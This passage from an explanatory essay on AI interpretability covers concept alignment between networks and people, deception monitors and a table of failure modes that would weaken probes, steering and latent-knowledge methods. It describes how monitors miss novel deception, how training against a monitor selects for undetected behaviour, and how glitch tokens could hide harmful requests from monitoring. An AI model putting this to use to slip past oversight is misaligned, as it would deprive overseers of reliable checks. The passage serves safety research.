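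Wang and colleagues say this was a fairly easy case because they already knew what bad behaviour to look for, the behaviour was common, and the models had changed only briefly and in one respect. A monitor for deception in a highly capable system would have to recognise kinds of deception nobody had seen before. If developers also trained the system to avoid setting off the monitor, they would be selecting for behaviour the monitor misses, as in the example with a million plans.

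### Narrowing the gap

If a network's concepts differ from ours, researchers can try to change them by training the network to group things as people do, for example by rewarding it for choosing the same odd one out from three objects. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but many stayed strange, which suggests that training on human judgements would bring some improvement but have limits. Human judgements also contain errors. Christiano and colleagues note that when people label a case wrongly, a human simulator matches the label and an honest translator does not, so more human data could favour the simulator over the translator.

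Rane and colleagues recommend aligning concepts before values, so that an AI doesn't misread what people want. Aligning concepts is easier for a child's idea of volume than for ideas like dignity, because people understand dignity differently and no simple experiment shows which concept somebody has.

People can also learn the machine's concepts. In 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed inventing new words for ideas that existing human vocabulary doesn't capture. A new word would let people refer to a machine concept without translating it into familiar ones. But they could still misunderstand the concept, just as Quine's linguist could learn to say "gavagai" at the right moments and be wrong about what it meant.

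Schut and colleagues (2025) went further and taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. This is encouraging for Olah's hope that people can, with effort, absorb concepts beyond their own. But grandmasters are unusually able students, and chess makes it easy to check whether a lesson has worked, because better moves lead to better results. If an AI had an unfamiliar concept of a good society, we would have no comparable test.

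### Which failures would harm which method

The failures described earlier would not affect all of these methods equally.

| Method | What would harm it most | What it could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe used as a monitor | A blind spot like KataGo's, because a missed case raises no alarm | Odd cues that only add false alarms |
| Steering | Information that the network holds but hardly uses, like AlexNet's information about shape | Mistakes on inputs that never come up in use |
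| Alignment by default | A cue that fits the training data as well as the intended concept does, like texture in ImageNet | Unusual internal organisation that still leads to the right goal |
| Retargeted search | Errors on extreme cases, like adversarial images and metamers | Very little, if the search is wide |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Concepts with no short translation into ours | Different concepts with a short translation |

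The reversal curse would mainly affect attempts to correct what a model believes, because models may store "A is B" separately from "B is A". It could also make a monitor unreliable if the monitor learned from statements in only one order.

Letter-counting errors are the least worrying of these failures, since neither a deception monitor nor a concept of human welfare depends on how words are spelled. Glitch tokens could matter more, because an attacker might hide a harmful request in text that the monitored model represents badly.
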